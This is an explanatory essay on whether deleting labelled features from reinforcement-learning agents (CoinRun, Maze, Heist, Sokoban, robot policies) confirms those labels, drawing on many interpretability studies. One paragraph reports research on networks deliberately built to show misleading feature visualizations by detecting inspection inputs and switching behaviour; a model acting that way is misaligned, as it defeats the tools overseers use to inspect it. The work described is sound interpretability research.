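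Measuring the agent's choices directly would be better. A researcher could place the coin on a ledge that the character can reach only by a detour, and count how often the original and edited agents take it. Coins on the main path would then no longer dominate the result. An even more sensitive test would use pairs of frames that are identical except that one includes a coin. For each pair, the researcher would record how much the coin changes the probability of every action in the original and edited networks. If the coin made the original agent more likely to jump towards the ledge, and the deletion removed most of that difference, the policy would have been using the coin signal. If the coin changed the value estimate but not the action probabilities, the detector would be real but would not affect where the agent goes.

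## Do deletions in similar agents give the same picture?

Deletions in similar agents give only partly the same picture. Nobody seems to have deleted a hazard detector from another agent and counted the deaths by cause, as Hilton and colleagues did in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). The nearest experiments differ in the game, the network or the kind of edit. In a maze agent, silencing one of eleven channels that track the goal had only a slight effect, probably because the others carry the same information. In a robot policy, deleting a feature chosen for certain tasks harmed other tasks nearly as much.

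### A maze agent with eleven cheese channels

In the Procgen game *Maze*, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play it with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied what this network does when the cheese is elsewhere. The mouse sometimes fetches the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right instead. The researchers concentrated on mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. In about 5,000 such mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

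The network has 15 convolutional layers and skip connections, whereas Hilton's group had used fewer layers and no skip connections. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map. The researchers moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose activity followed it.

The closest match to the buzzsaw deletion is a test of one of these, channel 55. Peli Grietzer set the channel to zero and looked at how the action probabilities changed in dozens of mazes. The edit weakened the pull of the cheese reliably but only slightly and, as far as anyone can judge by eye, changed nothing else. The small effect makes sense if ten other channels still show where the cheese is. In CoinRun, deleting roughly one channel out of 32 took the agent about 39% of the way to blindness.

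The 11 channels aren't identical, though. Artificially strong signals in channels 55 and 88 affected the mouse in similar ways, while a strong signal in channel 42 affected it only in certain parts of the maze.

Mini and colleagues tested all 11 channels together by replacing the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. In 200 mazes, such values changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for values from a maze with the cheese in a different place. The gap is about seven standard errors, so the policy does get the cheese's position from these channels. But the channels must also carry something else, or the 11% would be close to zero.

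A second test included a control that the CoinRun experiments lacked, a set of randomly chosen channels. It measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters only for the cheese channels, as their label predicts. However, about 70% of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) remains when the replacement values have the cheese in the right place. This dependence on position is weaker than Mini and colleagues would expect if the label were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the actions. The average could also hide a few large changes at important squares among many tiny ones.

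They also added a signal by setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, about nine times its usual strength at the cheese. This often made the mouse go to the matching place in the maze, so a channel can steer the agent even if the network can almost do without it. Adding a signal measures how strongly the later layers can respond to a channel, which deletion doesn't show because it measures only what the network loses while all the other channels keep working.

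Real cheese attracted the mouse more reliably than signals in all 11 channels did. The researchers conclude that the network also tracks cheese in ways they didn't find. That is plausible, but raising a single activation crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces, which could explain some of the shortfall.

### Subtracting the cheese from a whole layer

Before they found the channels, the researchers used a simpler method. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse at its starting square. The difference between the two sets of activations is the "cheese vector", a list of 32,768 numbers that covers all 128 channels. They subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step.

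At the starting square, the result is true by definition. If A₁ stands for the activations with cheese and A₀ for those without, then

A₁ − (A₁ − A₀) = A₀

and the rest of the network computes exactly what it would compute if there were no cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the activations are different and the equation no longer holds, so it is an open question whether the subtraction still works.

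Subtracting the cheese vector mostly made the mouse ignore the cheese. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect wasn't due to disturbance alone. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, the mouse behaved exactly as it did when the researchers removed the cheese, but in a few it behaved differently.

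This makes the subtraction more like the invisible-buzzsaw control than like a deletion. It removes most of what the cheese adds to every channel at one place in the picture, so it can't confirm the label of any particular channel. But silencing channel 55 alone barely weakened the pull of the cheese, while subtracting the difference in all 128 channels nearly eliminated it. The information must therefore be distributed over many channels of this layer.

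Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, forecast how the method would compare with Hilton's. Early on, Turner gave a 70% chance that subtracting vectors would perform at least as well as "the fancier buzzsaw edit". Turner lowered this to 40% on 4 March 2023, after realising that buzzsaws move around in the agent's field of view, and raised it to 60% five days later because of further results. Nobody seems to have run the comparison needed to resolve the forecast.

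Turner's worry was reasonable. The maze stays still in the picture while the mouse moves through it, so a vector tied to one place keeps matching the cheese. CoinRun's picture is centred on the character, so a buzzsaw slides across it as the character runs. A vector computed for a buzzsaw on the right would no longer match it a few steps later. Hilton's edit avoids this because it removes the same mixture of channels at every position. To adapt the cheese vector to CoinRun, a researcher could average the buzzsaw's effect over many positions into one list of 32 numbers and project that list out of the weights. This would be almost the same as Hilton's method, except that the list would come from pairs of pictures instead of attributions.

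### More agents with distributed signals

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, found more evidence that cheese signals are distributed. They trained a new *Maze* agent whose layers multiply two convolutions together instead of setting negative numbers to zero, which makes the weights easier to analyse. They then trained linear classifiers to detect from the activations whether one particular square contained cheese. At most points in the network, the classifiers were right almost every time. They split the weights of one classifier into separate mixtures of channels. The strongest mixture accounted for 30% of the variance, and 16 mixtures were needed to account for 90%.

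If the agent finds cheese the way the classifier does, deleting one direction would leave most of the signal. But a classifier can use directions that the agent ignores, and Oozeer and colleagues did not test this by deleting the cheese directions. They deleted filters to measure how many the agent needs, keeping only the strongest and counting the steps it took to solve 20 mazes. With two filters per channel left in the last convolutional layer, the agent did as well as before. With the whole layer deleted, it still solved the mazes, but more slowly. A skip connection carries the signal past that layer, and Hilton's network has no such connection.

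Researchers have deleted large groups of labelled channels from an agent that plays *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of this agent's memory by hand and labelled 59 of them "path channels", because activity at a square predicts which way a box or the agent will later move from there. Each direction of box movement has between three and six channels.

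They then erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, and let the network recompute those channels without that memory:

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The path channels matter more, even when the number of channels is equal. But a random 63% of them produced about 72% of the full effect, so the plan doesn't seem to depend on just one or two channels. Deleting a single path channel would probably do little even if its label were accurate, so a researcher who judged labels only by one-channel deletions would reject good ones.

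### One channel for several objects

When objects share a channel, a deletion may instead remove too much. A master's project at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, found signs of such sharing in *Heist*, another Procgen game. The agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. Its network, modelled on Hilton's, has five convolutional layers, and the agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Hilton's group thought that both few layers and varied levels were important for interpretable features.

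The main experiment used a T-shaped maze. At each step of one walk through it, the researcher made four versions of the frame that differed only in the object at the end of the corridor, which was either the gem or one of the three keys. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different average levels. During the walk, the averages for different objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a. The researcher proposes that the network distinguishes the objects by how active a channel is, not by which channel is active.

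Suppose a channel's level is 1 for the blue key, 2 for the green key, 3 for the red key and 4 for the gem. Deleting the channel sets all four levels to zero. The agent could no longer tell the objects apart, and it might treat them all as the blue key, whose level is closest to zero. This result would be very different from the CoinRun table, where deaths rose mainly in one column.

The correlations are weaker evidence for sharing than they seem. The four frames differ only in one small object, so most of what drives a channel's average is the same in all of them, and the averages would correlate in almost any network. Averaging over the whole map also hides localized responses. If a map has 256 positions and a key detector has an activation of 5 at one of them, the average rises by only 0.02. The published summary gives figures for layers 1a, 2a, 3a and 4a but none for 2b, where Hilton's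 group found its detectors.

Some channels in layer 1a did specialise. Five could each pick out the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five could do the same for the red key, and three for the gem. These channels may just be colour filters, and deleting the blue ones might also make the agent worse at seeing blue locks.

Experiments that changed the agent's behaviour better support the idea that activation levels matter. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm, the unmodified agent went for the blue key first in 93% of attempts. Adding 4.8 to every activation in layer 4a made it choose the green key in 94% of attempts. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52%. The agent could still find its way around, but the researcher could not predict which offset would lead to which object.

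The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit. In one channel of layer 4a, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Raising all the activations would therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This works only if later layers receive the negative numbers, and in Hilton's network they would not, because it sets negative numbers to zero after each layer.

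To test the explanation, the researcher zeroed the activations in chosen regions of the map. The agent avoided those regions, though nothing blocked its path, and went to the remaining one every time. It did so whichever object was in the region. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce the effect, and taking a single channel out of that set lowered the success rate by up to 25%. Zeroing many channels in part of the picture thus made the *Heist* agent ignore a place. This is close to the reverse of Hilton's buzzsaw deletion, which removes roughly one channel over the whole picture and makes the agent ignore one kind of object.

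A sparse autoencoder might separate the detectors for each key if they existed but overlapped in the same channels. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. Autoencoders with four times as many features as channels reproduced layers 3a and 4a almost perfectly, and the agent played as well with the reproduced activations as with the real ones. But their features behaved like the original channels. When the researcher raised one feature at one position, it could attract the agent to different objects depending on the value it was raised to.

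The researcher points out that most of those values were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The later layers never received such values in training, so their response may not reflect what they do in ordinary play. Setting regions to zero gives stronger evidence because zero is within the normal range. But these results come mostly from a single saved version of one network.

Sparse fine-tuning retrains a network while changing as few weights as possible, without starting from an object label. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports that this method picked out small, separate groups of weights that determine which rewards the agent pursues. A precise edit might therefore be possible even in a network whose channels serve several goals, but a person looking at example images might never find it.

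### Swapping one feature for another

*Saliency as causality* describes the only other experiment on a CoinRun buzzsaw signal, a buzzsaw-for-box swap. The swap reportedly made the agent jump onto buzzsaws more often, but the statistics for this result are still missing.

The draft describes a similar swap for chasms, some of which have an island in the middle. According to the draft, the agent then died in chasms much more often, as if it expected to land on an island. But the researchers reportedly replaced the direction for island chasms with the direction for plain chasms, which should make the agent overlook real islands rather than expect ones that aren't there. Either the description of the swap or the explanation seems to be backwards, and we can't tell which without numbers.

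The agent in the draft also differs from Hilton's in ways that could affect the result. Its directions are mixtures of many neurons, chosen because they explain most of the variation in its memory's activity. The researchers had turned off the game's background images so that a second network could learn to simulate the game. In Hilton's agent, the background caused one of the two known false detections, so a plain black background may make object signals look cleaner than they would in the full game. The draft's result is consistent with the buzzsaw deletion but adds very little evidence.

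### Deleting features from robot policies

Robot policies are much larger networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features tied to events such as grasping or releasing an object. They found the key moments in each recorded movement of the robot arm, grouped similar moments into events, and ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how sharply their activity changed at those events. They then zeroed the top features one at a time while the policy carried out simulated tasks, and did the same with randomly chosen features for comparison.

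| Part of the policy | Success before | After deleting an event feature | After deleting a random feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language part | about 97% | 94–96% | about 96% |
| π0.5, movement part | 96.4% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, as in CoinRun, deleting one well-chosen feature did far more damage than deleting a random one. But success fell by nearly the same amount on other tasks as on the tasks for which Jin and colleagues had chosen the feature. They conclude that many of these features are involved in movements that the tasks share. The equivalent in CoinRun would be if deleting the buzzsaw detector caused about as many extra deaths from enemies as from buzzsaws.

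In π0.5, deleting single features from the vision and language part had little effect, which could mean either that those features are unimportant or that other features compensate for their loss. In the movement part, deleting almost any highly ranked feature made performance collapse, so a collapse is weak evidence of what the deleted feature represents.

The success rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A robot that fails to put a bowl on a plate gets the same score whether it missed the bowl or dropped it. Hilton's count of deaths by cause is much closer to the label it tests. Jin and colleagues did measure one movement directly, which was how high the arm lifted a bowl. Amplifying one feature by half raised the bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task, and amplifying another raised it 7.2 cm higher in a second task. Every trial still succeeded. The researchers had picked one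 of those two features at random, so a feature can have a specific and useful effect even when it wasn't chosen for its label.

### When does deleting one feature work?

These experiments differ from Hilton's in too many ways to show why the CoinRun result was cleaner. Still, they suggest what a network and a game need for deleting one feature to be informative.

Most of an object's signal has to be in one direction, and that direction must not do much else. Hilton's slimmed-down design probably helps, since the larger *Maze* network spread its cheese signal over at least 11 channels. If the *Heist* results are right, though, that design may not be enough. The tasks may matter too. In *Heist*, the agent has to go to every object, so one set of channels can serve for all of them. In *Maze*, the mouse may need to know where the cheese is from anywhere in the maze, whereas a buzzsaw in CoinRun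 matters only when it is close.

It also helps if the object is rare in the picture, because zero is then an ordinary value for its detector and means the object is absent. In the *Heist* agent, large negative values seem to mean that something is left to collect, and zero that nothing is. Setting such a channel to zero would therefore signal that nothing is left to collect, rather than remove the information.

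The number of goals an agent has affects how a deletion changes its behavior. Without its buzzsaw detector, the CoinRun agent keeps running right but dies at buzzsaws. The maze agent has a second goal, so when it can't detect the cheese, it heads for the corner. That change is easy to see at a decision square but invisible in a maze where both goals lie along the same path.

Finally, the object has to appear in many places. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) argue in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that editing one feature can't show whether a robot policy responds to an object or to the place where that object was during training, because every learned feature mixes the two. They recorded a policy's activations during one task and fed them back in while the robot faced a different scene. With π0.5, the arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. CoinRun's coins have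 this problem, but its buzzsaws largely avoid it because every level puts them somewhere new.

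## How far does a deletion confirm a label read off pictures?

The deletions are good evidence that the policy uses both features to avoid roughly the hazards named in their labels. They are weaker evidence about what the features respond to, which is what the labels describe. Hilton and colleagues offered the deletions as a "quantitative validation" of their analysis, but a label like "this feature detects buzzsaws" combines at least five claims, and the deletions support some of them better than others.

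| Claim | Buzzsaw detector | Detector of left-moving enemies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It responds to the labelled object | Supported | Supported |
| It responds to nothing else | False in at least one frame, otherwise barely tested | Unclear, because deaths from right-moving enemies also rose |
| The policy uses it | Strongly supported | Strongly supported |
| The policy uses it to avoid that object | Strongly supported | Supported for enemies, less clearly for their direction |
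| It is the only way the agent detects the object | Refuted | Untested |

The deletion supports the first claim indirectly. If the buzzsaw detector is a single channel, each extra death at a buzzsaw must trace back to a frame in which that channel was active. There were more than 1,200 extra deaths, so the channel must often be active when a buzzsaw is near.

The second claim is strictly false for buzzsaws, since the detector once responded to a crouching grey-blue character. The deletion can't show how common such errors are. It removes all of the channel's responses, but only those that matter for survival affect the death count. If the channel also responded to every harmless box and the policy ignored those responses, the results would look the same.

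The last claim fails because the deletion left the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues don't report a control with invisible enemies, which would test the claim for enemies.

### Why the result favours the labels

Hilton and colleagues named the features before editing the network, so each label implied a prediction that could have failed. After they deleted the supposed buzzsaw detector, the agent failed 1,232 more levels overall and died at buzzsaws in 1,239 more. If the feature had tracked walls, the extra failures should have occurred at walls.

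A general loss of skill would have produced a different mix of failures. Causes other than buzzsaws accounted for 36 of the original agent's 73 failures, but only 29 of the edited agent's 1,305. If the edit had made every kind of failure more common in proportion, there would have been about 640 such failures instead of 29.

Two successful predictions are few. The main analysis labelled four directions, and assigning those four labels at random would make both tested labels correct one time in 12. The size and selectivity of the effects are therefore more convincing than the number of matches.

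The result is also evidence for using attribution and dataset examples to choose and name features, but not for using optimised images, which were not used to obtain it.

The success is probably due in large part to attribution, because a feature can respond clearly to something without affecting the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that the features whose activations best matched a concept were relatively poor at making a language model write about it. Hoang (2026) reports in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects.

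Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why this happens. On ordinary inputs, a network's activations vary in only some directions. An edit can push the activations in another direction, and two networks that agree on every ordinary input may respond differently to that push. So a score based only on activations and outputs can't, in general, determine what an edit will do. A gradient can help because it measures how the network would respond to a small change.

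In one example, a language model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that a standard score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, though the edit was only a quarter as large. Over many single-feature deletions in four model-autoencoder pairs, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, while a linear fit between activations and outputs did so in only 17–35%.

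This supports the way Hilton's group chose features, though the CoinRun deletions were a harder test of attribution. Guo and colleagues took gradients of the same output that they later measured, whereas Hilton's group took gradients of the value function and then counted deaths, which depend on the policy.

### What can the strongest examples hide?

In the 2021 comment about moved coins, Hilton warned that dataset examples show only the extremes, so coins may appear in most of a feature's strongest examples even if the feature gives them little weight. Hilton thought the same had happened with the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction, which the network often uses for plain platforms.

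Suppose, for example, that a channel has an activation of 4 at the end of a platform, or 5 if there is also a buzzsaw there. Out of 1,000 platform ends, 50 have a buzzsaw. The 50 strongest examples will all contain buzzsaws, although 95% of the places that activate the channel do not. Someone who looked only at those examples would call it a buzzsaw detector.

A deletion can expose this mistake if the policy also relies on the channel to land on platforms, because the edited agent would then miss landings as well as hit buzzsaws. When Hilton's group deleted the buzzsaw detector, deaths from other causes didn't rise, so the policy doesn't seem to rely on that channel for landing. But the channel could still respond to platforms without affecting survival.

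Checking what a feature responds to requires measuring both how often the labelled object is present when the feature is active and how often the feature is active when the object is present. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets. The label "animal" passes the first check because every image that activates the neuron contains an animal, and "dog" passes the second because every image of a dog activates it, but only "pet" passes both. CoinRun's software stores the position of every buzzsaw, so a researcher could make both measurements for the channel and nearby buzzsaws, but Hilton and colleagues report neither.

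### Could the feature detect something that accompanies buzzsaws?

A feature that responds to something that always appears with buzzsaws, perhaps the scenery around them, could also pass the deletion test. The invisible-buzzsaw control largely rules out scenery alone as the agent's cue.

The policy might jump only when one channel detects the scenery that usually surrounds a buzzsaw and another detects some part of the buzzsaw itself. Deleting either channel would then cause deaths at buzzsaws, so the scenery channel would look like a buzzsaw detector.

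The feature could also respond to part of the drawing, such as a grey curved edge. This is more plausible, because the buzzsaw detector also responded to a grey-blue character and the network seems to rely on small pixel patterns. A grey-edge detector would pass both tests, because the edge disappears when the buzzsaw does. The difference between "buzzsaw" and "grey curved edge" hardly matters in the normal game, but it would if someone repainted the buzzsaws and expected the agent to keep avoiding them.

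Researchers have found many features of this kind in language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested features that seemed to respond to reasoning. The researchers inserted the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and data, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active, though some responded only weakly. Many of these features therefore respond at least partly to words that often accompany reasoning.

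Even an accurate label may apply to more than one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found a single human-written label attached to 101 different features in two language models. CoinRun has the same problem on a smaller scale, with "buzzsaw" in the labels of two of the 16 activation-based directions. Successfully deleting one doesn't show that the other has the same role.

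### Which controls are missing?

Nobody has reported how often deleting an arbitrary channel of layer 2b would increase buzzsaw deaths. The enemy deletion, one comparison, left them unchanged. But deleting a channel for platform edges might make the agent mistime its jumps and land on buzzsaws more often. If several such channels had large effects, a rise in buzzsaw deaths would be weaker evidence for the label "buzzsaw".

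Deleting random directions would be too easy a comparison. In a space of 32 channels, a random direction's squared overlap with any one channel averages 1/32, so deleting it would leave about 97% of the squared strength of a one-channel buzzsaw signal. Deleting each of the other channels in turn would be a tougher test, especially if the researcher compared channels that are about equally active.

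*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a particle physics network, sets a stricter standard. It calls a feature causal only if deleting or changing it has a large effect that exceeds the effect of matched controls and is specific to the concept. The CoinRun deletions had large effects that were largely specific to the concept, but they had no matched controls.

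*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) suggests a way to put a number on specificity. It divides the intended effect of a deletion by the average size of the unintended ones, so that a ratio near 1 means general damage. Applied to the counts of deaths, this gives:

| Detector deleted | Intended change | Average size of other changes | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buzzsaw | 1,239 | 2.3 | about 530 |
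| Enemy, if only left-moving enemies count as intended | 453 | 29 | about 16 |
| Enemy, if both directions count as intended | 538 | 1 | about 540 |

The two large ratios are imprecise because their denominators are small changes that chance alone could produce. Still, the deleted enemy feature looks much more specific when labeled "enemy" than when labeled "enemy moving left", though enemies that turn around could explain the difference.

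Another missing test is to switch the detector on where there is no buzzsaw, as Mini and colleagues did with a cheese channel in the maze agent. If the signal alone is enough, the agent should jump and the value estimate should fall.

Such a test needs care, because an edit can produce the expected behaviour by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give an example with three channels. Later layers ignore the first channel and add up the other two:

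output = second channel + third channel

Input A produces the activations (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0). The outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third channel. Now suppose that a researcher believes the relevant direction is an equal mixture of the first two channels. The part of A along that direction is (1, 1, 0). Adding it to B gives

(0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0), with output 1

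B now has the same output as A, but this may not confirm the researcher's choice. The edit took its signal from a channel that later layers ignore and wrote it into one that is normally inactive.

The same numbers show that a deletion can also mislead. Removing the direction from A gives

(2, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1), with output 0

The output drops to B's level although the third channel hasn't changed. This can't happen when the deleted direction is a single channel. Deleting the first or second channel alone leaves A's output at 1, and only deleting the third lowers it to 0. Because the directions in CoinRun are nearly one-hot, deleting them gives results that are easier to trust than deleting broad mixtures.

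It is also unknown whether the result would hold in another training run. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, studied a milder form of this problem in networks that process photographs. Li kept each network fixed, trained several sparse autoencoders on the same layer from different random starts, and paired their most similar features. Li then deleted the two features in each pair separately. A pair passed if the two effects on the network's output differed by at most half the size of the first effect.

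Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. None passed when one autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the pairs. So deleting a similar-looking feature may not have the same effect. Retraining a CoinRun agent changes the whole network, which could make the differences larger. But deaths by cause are easy to compare between agents even if their channels don't match.

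### How well do pictures predict causes?

Much of the earlier research on feature visualization used optimised images to study photo classifiers. One argument for these images was that they show what causes a neuron to respond, not just what tends to appear alongside the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the images help people identify that cause.

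Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel, then two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each. They had to choose the copy that activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right about 67% of the time with optimised images, 66–67% with dataset examples and other kinds of picture, and 60% with no example images. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time.

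Dataset examples were about as useful as optimised images, but neither helped much. The task was probably harder than labelling CoinRun features, because photographs contain far more kinds of objects than CoinRun does, and the researchers picked channels at random, whereas Hilton's group concentrated on a few directions with large attributions. But the study shows that people can look at strong examples and still be poor at predicting the effect of a change.

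In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose optimised images were deliberately misleading. In one design, a neuron responded to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image could show a donut. An added part of the network detected whether the input was a photograph or an optimised image and switched the neuron's behaviour accordingly. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

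Nobody designed the CoinRun agent to deceive, so a second experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant. They compared how an ordinary photo classifier processed optimised images and photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, an optimised image of a cat produced activations no more similar to those from cat photographs than photographs of other things did. They recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and warn that someone could manipulate dataset examples too.

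Since then, much of the field has moved to sparse autoencoders, and researchers increasingly treat a feature's description as a hypothesis to test. In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of inputs that strongly activate the feature. The evidence is moderate if the label predicts when the feature will be active on new inputs, and stronger if it also holds up on cases chosen to mislead. They grade claims about a feature's role in the computation separately, and count it as moderate evidence if editing the feature changes behaviour as predicted.

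By these criteria, the CoinRun work provides moderate evidence that the features affect the agent's behaviour, and the invisible-buzzsaw control adds a little more. The evidence that the labels are literally correct is closer to weak, because Hilton and colleagues did not systematically check them on new frames.

### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour comes from?

Research on language models has made many people wary of using edits as confirmation. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J reproduces correctly, such as the country where a university is located. To find where the model stores a fact, they scrambled the name in the question, restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They then edited the weights of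 one layer to make the model give a false answer.

The edits worked about equally well whether or not the edited layer was one where restoring activations had shown an effect. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the results of the restoration test raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model carries information is a different problem from finding the best place to change its answer. If so, a successful edit may be no evidence of where the information was.

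Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness. Earlier work had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as where it represents truth. A simple edit to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads usually did little. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads often worked just as well, and five of 24 randomly chosen single heads were enough on their own.

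These results are a limited objection to the CoinRun deletions. The edits in both studies were optimised to produce a particular behaviour, and a powerful enough search can often find such an edit in many parts of a network. Hilton's deletion involves no optimisation once the direction is fixed. It removes an existing signal and can't add an instruction to run into buzzsaws. The results do count against the claim that buzzsaw avoidance is located in the deleted channel, but the agent's partial blindness had already ruled out the strong form of that claim.

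Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* that a plain deletion can also fail to confirm a label. They tested the small language model GPT-2 on 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". One feature of a sparse autoencoder was on average about 56 times as active when the model failed as when it succeeded. An automatic labelling system had labelled this feature as one for cryptographic keys.

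The feature was almost inactive except in the 45 sentences where the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed 42 of these but only 19 of the other 255. Deleting the feature didn't help, as the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two. This result doesn't support the obvious explanation that the model treated door keys as encryption keys and failed to track the names.

The feature reliably indicated that the sentence mentioned keys, but such sentences were hard for some other reason, or for a reason spread over several features. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with four other random sets of sentences, the failures on "the keys" remained, but a different feature ranked first each time.

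Before the CoinRun edits, the evidence for the buzzsaw detector was already better than this, since attribution had linked it to the value function. But it could have failed in the same way, because the feature might have accompanied danger without influencing the agent's actions. The deletion ruled that out. If the deletion had changed nothing, the result would have been harder to interpret, because other channels might have taken over the feature's role.

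### Does a small game allow a sharper test?

A reasonable defense of the CoinRun result is that most of these problems come from larger networks with less clear-cut outcomes. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had only 45 relevant sentences, and Wang and Veitch needed another language model to judge whether answers were truthful. CoinRun, by contrast, has thousands of levels and a clear cause for most deaths.

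The outcomes also match the labels unusually well. If a feature is correctly labeled "buzzsaw", deleting it should cause more deaths at buzzsaws but no more at enemies, and the same set of levels tests both predictions. By contrast, someone who deletes a "truthfulness" feature has to decide what counts as less truthful.

However, counting deaths can only distinguish between labels that predict different deaths. "Buzzsaw", "grey curved edge" and "buzzsaw-like shape next to typical scenery" all predict more deaths at buzzsaws in the normal game, so testing another 10,000 levels would not help distinguish them. A researcher would have to draw a new object, such as a harmless grey boulder, and see whether the detector responds to it and the original agent jumps over it.
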